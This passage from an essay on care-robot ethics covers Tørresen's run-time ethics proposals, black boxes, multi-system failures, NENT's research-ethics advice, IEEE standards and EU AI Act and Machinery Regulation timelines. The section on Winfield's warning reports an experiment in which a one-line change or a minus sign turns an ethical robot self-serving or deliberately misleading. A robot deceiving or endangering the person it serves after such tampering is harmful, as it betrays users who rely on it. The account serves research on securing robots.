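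The robot had asked aloud for help with its connection problem several times, but it had asked Rose, who probably had not understood. So besides deciding when to contact a human, the robot must choose the right person and a working way to reach them, and it should check that someone has received the message. Winfield and colleagues recommend a backup link through the mobile phone network and an alert to a maintenance engineer when the connection fails.

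Their black box would record sensor data, movements, speech and the AI's main decisions, overwriting the oldest data when full. For a robot like Pepper, this would include camera images and sound, which conflicts with Tørresen's wish to collect less private data. He doesn't discuss how to reconcile the two. A sensible compromise would be to store only data from the less intrusive sensors, keep it inside the robot for a day or so, and let investigators open it only after an incident, though they might then sometimes fail to find the cause.

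### When several systems decide together

In the University of Oslo text for their 2022 tutorial, Tørresen and his co-organisers wrote that fully autonomous systems need specific attention if they interact and make decisions together. He usually illustrates this with the power-station story from *Moral Machines*.

Something similar can happen in a flat if the robot switches off its radar because the woman has closed the bathroom door. The smart-home system detects no movement and records that she is out, so the municipality's scheduling program cancels her evening visit. Each system has followed a reasonable rule, and a user assessment module that checked only the robot would find nothing wrong.

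Rose's home had a related weakness. It could detect a fall in several ways, but the robot could not raise the alarm through any of them without the hub.

Besides automatic limits and alerts to an operator, Tørresen mentions Winfield's proposal that robots share parts of their internal models with each other. In the bathroom example, the robot would only need to report that it had switched its radar off, so that the other systems wouldn't interpret the missing data as a sign that no one was there.

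### Winfield's warning

Winfield, who has built ethical robots himself, raised serious objections to them in June 2026 at a robot ethics workshop in Vienna where Tørresen also spoke. According to Robohub's *Reflections from ICRA 2026* (2026), he warned that programming ethics into robots could remove moral responsibility from the people who make them, and that hackers could always turn an ethical robot into an unethical one.

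Winfield's experiment with Vanderelst shows how easily an ethical robot can be made unethical. They changed a single line of code so that the robot scored its own outcome instead of the human's, and it went straight for the correct button, ignoring her. They then put a minus sign in front of the human's score. Using the same predictions it had used to help her, the robot now pointed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the right one, and did nothing when she was already making a mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that a secure server that checks each robot's ethical rules would stop a determined attacker, and they call for legislation.

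Tørresen's reply is to use passwords and similar measures to limit people's ability to manipulate the system. His proposal also implies, though he doesn't say so, that a module that can only stop the robot or call a person gives an attacker fewer options than one that chooses among all possible actions. The minus sign would still do damage, however, because the robot would call when the woman was fine and not when she fell.

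The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. After an accident, the manufacturer could blame the ethics module, the module's supplier could blame the settings, and the municipality could reply that it had bought an "ethical" robot. The nurse who missed an alert at 4 a.m. might then take the blame, so handing over to a person can protect the manufacturer better than the patient. Winfield and colleagues mention the existing term "moral crumple zones" for situations in which human operators are blamed for errors not entirely in their control.

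Tørresen would answer that machine checks add to the duties of designers, procurers and users and do not replace them. But in his 2024 slides he also warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign as a system becomes more adaptive, autonomous and complex, and listing the people with duties does not divide the blame among them. The two-minute timer suggests a better answer. Engineers who leave out run-time ethics still make a moral decision when they choose what the robot does by default. If they write down the threshold, the reasons for it and who approved it, an investigator can trace the decision to a person. Winfield's objection, though strong against a vague "ethical reasoning engine", is much weaker against a documented rule for calling a nurse.

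Stephen Cave and three co-authors raise other risks in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019). Machines that embody one set of values could marginalise others, and people who rely on machines for moral decisions may become worse at making them. If one company sells the same threshold to every municipality, for instance, families with different ideas of privacy will have to live with it. Tørresen accepts in the 2018 review that no one can easily build all the world's religious and philosophical traditions into a machine. He also wants people to stay competent to judge automatic decisions, but he does not explain how a carer would maintain that skill if the robot handled the ordinary cases.

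### Who decides what is good for her?

At the Vienna workshop, Praminda Caleb-Solly of the University of Nottingham asked participants to look for the safety risks of a robot that helps a schoolteacher recovering from a stroke at home. Robohub's reporter writes that her group kept asking how ethical it is to make design choices that take away some of a person's autonomy in the name of their best interests.

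Suppose the teacher wants to practise on the stairs. If the robot blocks her way, it prevents a fall today, but she may never regain the strength to climb them alone. Tørresen combines designer duties with run-time checks, but these don't settle whether the robot should block her, because the designers and the robot could both do their jobs perfectly and still keep her downstairs. He wants robots to adapt to their users and preserve users' privacy, but he doesn't say how much risk a user may choose to take.

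*Machine ethics in care* discusses making the machine a "moral avatar" of its user, so that it would act on her values rather than the manufacturer's. This would give the teacher more authority, although a stroke can affect judgement, and she may want different things in March than in January. It would be simpler to agree on the rules with her while she is well enough to discuss them. She might decide that the robot may warn her on the stairs but not block them. She might also decide that if she falls and tells it not to call anyone, it should wait ten minutes and ask again.

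## How do his proposals relate to research ethics, IEEE standards and European law?

In November 2019, Norway's National Committee for Research Ethics in Science and Technology (NENT) published nine points of advice on AI research in its *Statement on research ethics in artificial intelligence*. The committee had received 13 responses to a consultation and reviewed eight international documents. Tørresen was one of its 15 members. He also belonged to its working group on AI, according to dScience's *Research Ethics in AI and Robotics*, a University of Oslo lunch seminar notice. The whole committee stands behind the statement, so it does not record his personal views.

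Tørresen mostly addresses the people who build, buy and use robots. NENT wrote mainly for researchers and their institutions, whom Norway's Research Ethics Act already requires to make sure their work is ethically sound. The committee only gives advice, and it offers the nine points as a starting point for reflection and discussion.

### Nine points for researchers

Four of the points concern autonomous systems: protecting human dignity, assigning responsibility, making systems inspectable and informing the public. Two points on AI's effects on society cover uncertainty and the involvement of citizens. The other three, on large data sets, cover privacy, data quality and fair access.

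In its discussion of dignity, NENT uses the term "ethics by design". It took the idea from "data protection by design and by default" in privacy law and widened it to include a system's likely effects on people and society. NENT also says researchers should assess the context of the system they are developing, which is close to Tørresen's view that where to use a robot is an ethical decision.

The committee's discussion of responsibility covers "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about weapons and self-driving cars. In the strict sense, an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, so a night nurse responsible for thirty homes does not control the robots in them. A milder sense only requires designers to make the system reliable and predictable. "Meaningful" often refers to whether a person has time to step in.

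NENT also separates responsibility for research from responsibility for its later use, but gives researchers a share of both. If a company commissions the work or plans to sell the result, researchers should assess the risks of further use with outside partners. Before handing over a robot, for example, the Oslo group could ask a municipality what it will do with the carers' hours, a question Tørresen tends to leave to politicians.

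Tørresen sat on the committee, but none of its nine points calls for machines that make ethical decisions themselves, which is the most distinctive part of his thesis. The committee holds that people, not machines, must ultimately have control and be morally responsible. Tørresen could accept that and still want a robot that can determine when to call somebody.

NENT's definition of inspectability covers where the data came from and how the system reached its decision. The committee distinguishes two kinds of "black box": models too complicated for anyone to follow, and systems that a company could explain but keeps secret for security or commercial reasons. A company can reveal how a secret fall detector works if a buyer insists, but a contract can't make an overly complicated model understandable. NENT accepts that a system nobody can inspect will often perform better. It asks researchers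 to disclose and justify choosing such a system, and to aim for "glass boxes".

On uncertainty, the committee goes further than Tørresen's usual advice to foresee problems. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows a new technology's effects well enough to regulate it early on, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late. For example, a municipality might cut carers' posts before it finds out that robots leave people lonelier. NENT therefore wants researchers to state how certain their results are and to take precautions where harm is plausible but unproven. It also treats the consequences of not developing a technology as uncertain.

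On privacy, NENT's main rule is informed consent. It warns that anonymous data can become personal again when combined with other data. Researchers must also state a specific purpose, and "developing AI" is too vague. Naming the kind of AI and its expected tasks would probably be enough. The committee passes on advice from Norway's data protection authority to start with limited training data and add more when the need is clearer, which fits Tørresen's preference for sensors that collect less data.

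Yet NENT also wants data sources to be publicly available so that others can check the research. It doesn't explain how to do this with recordings made in someone's bathroom. Publishing the radar data but not the camera images might be a reasonable compromise, though radar recordings of a known person are still personal data.

The people most affected must have a say in decisions, including a debate about the purpose of the research. This goes further than asking them to test a robot whose main purpose is already settled, as it was with the MECS safety alarm.

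### Principles and vocabularies from the IEEE

One of the documents NENT reviewed was *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guideline that consolidates the expertise of more than 250 people. The 2017 version set out general principles, including human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse. Such principles help a team ask the right questions while planning a system, but they do not specify details such as how many minutes a robot should wait before calling for help.

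IEEE 7007-2021 is much more technical. It is an ontology for "ethically driven" robots and automation, a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them so that people and programs can use them consistently. According to the University of Oslo text for the 2022 tutorial, this formal representation could help people draft regulations.

A shared vocabulary could help prevent the misunderstanding between the robot and the smart home about the radar, because they would at least need different terms for "the radar is off" and "the radar detected nobody". But meeting the standard would not show that a robot is ethical, since it could use every term correctly and still leave her on the floor until morning.

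Tørresen's tutorial also covered a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries approved in 2021, and the European Union's plans for AI law. He presents these documents to other researchers, whereas he helped to produce the NENT statement.

### From European guidelines to binding duties

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published voluntary guidelines for trustworthy AI with seven requirements, which NENT also reviewed. The EU's AI Act later made many of the same ideas binding, but most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) deals with health and safety.

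| Tørresen's measure | Expert group's requirement | AI Act, for high-risk systems | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing problems during design | Technical robustness and safety | Risk management throughout the system's life | Risk assessment, including foreseeable misuse |
| Less-intrusive sensors, local processing | Privacy and data governance | Rules on training data | No specific rule |
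| Inspectability | Transparency | Automatic logs, and instructions that help users interpret results | One-year record of safety decisions |
| Contacting a human or stopping | Human agency and oversight | People must be able to override and stop the system | Emergency stop, and correction possible at all times |
| Passwords and authentication | Technical robustness and safety | Cybersecurity | Protection of safety software against tampering |
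| Run-time ethical reasoning | No separate requirement | No separate duty | No separate duty |

The expert group comes closest to proposing run-time ethical reasoning. It suggests, among other technical methods, a robot-like cycle of sensing, planning and acting in which the system considers only plans that meet the requirements. Neither law requires such a component, so a manufacturer could comply with both without building Tørresen's user assessment module.

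Several rules in the Machinery Regulation seem well suited to care robots. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way its operators can understand. It must not act outside its defined task and movement space, or change its own settings while learning if the change could create a hazard. This last rule limits the adaptive robots that Tørresen wants. A robot may learn when its owner likes breakfast, for example, but it may not learn to exceed a safe speed limit.

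The rule on records is narrower than his idea of inspectability. The machine must be able to record data about its safety software's decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The European Union allows this record to be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies. The rule doesn't give a daughter the right to see the record if she wants to know why the robot didn't call. A black box that overwrites its oldest data, like the one Winfield and colleagues proposed, would need enough storage for a year of safety decisions.

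The regulation also covers harmful actions better than failures to help. It requires that a lost network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and its examples of such situations include machines that start unexpectedly, fail to stop or drop what they are holding. Rose's robot did none of these things when it failed to call for help. A lawyer could argue that the missing alarm was itself a hazard, but the examples make that argument difficult.

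### The dates as they stand in December 2026

The programme texts for robot ethics workshops in May 2024 and August 2025 describe the AI Act and a "new Machinery Directive" as recent proposals. But the EU had already adopted the machinery law in June 2023, as a regulation that applies directly in member states rather than a directive. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a year before the second workshop.

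Most of the AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties matter most for Tørresen's measures, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

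The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Because of the July amendment, the AI Act's main duties will no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Norway is not an EU member, so such laws apply there only after a separate decision to include them in the European Economic Area agreement.

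### One robot, several classifications

The robot that the municipality may give to the 84-year-old woman has a motor and moving parts, so it looks like machinery. But the Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances that come under other electrical or radio-equipment rules, probably including robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether a robot that fetches a glass of water is also a household appliance.

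If the robot is machinery, how its AI is classified depends on what each part does. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the July amendment, a function that only assists the user or adds convenience is not a safety function. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds the condition that a failure must not put anyone's health or safety at risk. A program that reminds the woman of a hairdresser's appointment easily meets this condition, but the program that moves the arm may not.

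If the robot uses machine learning to avoid bumping into her, that is a safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires a special assessment procedure for safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The AI duties for the robot would then come through future additions to that regulation. Manufacturers may well argue about whether "self-evolving" covers a network that they trained in a factory and that no longer changes in the home.

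Other functions could bring the robot under different rules. If the manufacturer sells the radar as a way to detect illness from her breathing, the robot may be a medical device, and the AI Act's high-risk duties could apply directly from August 2028. If the robot reads her emotions from her face, it falls under Annex III, and the high-risk duties apply from December 2027. Data protection law applies to her personal data whichever functions the robot has.

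The municipality's software may be high-risk even if the robot is not. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential services. The scheduling program that cancels her evening visit could fall into this category, even though it cannot physically strike anyone.

A municipality that buys early may also have to wait for legal protection. If a high-risk model is already on the market when the duties begin, the manufacturer can keep selling it without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. The European Union gives systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. Tørresen's inclusion of procurers is useful here because a municipality can require logs, a stop function and human contact in its contract without waiting for the law.

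The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so NENT's advice may matter more than product law for an Oslo prototype used there. Researchers will find it harder to rely on the exclusion when they take the robot to a care facility.

### Committee, workshops and magazine

Tørresen has also tried to get more roboticists to work on these questions. The robot ethics committee of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society restarted in 2024 after some years of little activity, with him as corresponding co-chair. That May, a full-day workshop at the robotics conference ICRA covered ethical, legal and user perspectives, and its organisers planned to invite researchers whose papers were accepted to contribute to a journal issue. The shorter workshop in Los Angeles in August 2025 was partly meant to recruit committee members. Another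 followed in Vienna in June 2026.

The journal issue appeared in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine in December 2025, with Tørresen as one of six guest editors. In its call for papers, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society asked for case studies, legal work, standards and universal design, and for views on which problems are specific to robots. In their editorial, Tørresen and colleagues ask for more attention to human–robot interaction. The call for papers presents ethical measures as a way to make robots "more acceptable and trustworthy" and to open new directions for research. Tørresen's tutorials take the same optimistic approach, which starts from what researchers and developers can do.

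*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, which the same magazine accepted, emphasizes institutions more. Its 31 authors developed it from a 2023 seminar in Germany. They agree with Tørresen that designers should consider privacy, safety and accountability from the start, but they state that "responsible robotics" refers to human responsibility, not to a property of the machine. They ask universities to teach future engineers about misuse and alternatives to robots, companies to train users and cooperate with regulators, and governments to enforce rules and keep them up to date. They also ask why a prototype should be created at all, and where and by whom.

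One of their examples shows why good design may not be enough. A robot vacuum cleaner recorded a person using the bathroom, and, according to Araiza-Illan and colleagues, people at the robot company spread the footage on social media. A thermal camera would have made the footage less revealing, but somebody would still have had to decide who could see it, check that staff followed the rules and deal with those who did not.

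The roadmap's most practical proposal is to have an accountable independent organisation verify a robot before its release. The organisation would inspect the robot both switched off and running, test it under normal and abnormal conditions, compare measurements with the specified limits, and review the circuit diagrams, software, risk assessment and other documents. Someone would also need to be clearly responsible for later updates, because new software may change the behaviour of a robot that has already passed.

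Such a check would cost money and might keep small research groups out of the market. It would still fill a gap in Tørresen's scheme, because his list of designers, procurers and users includes nobody whose job is to check the others. European law requires an outside assessment only for some robots. The woman's robot would probably need one if its collision avoidance kept learning in her home, but perhaps not if it only carried her glass and reminded her about the hairdresser.
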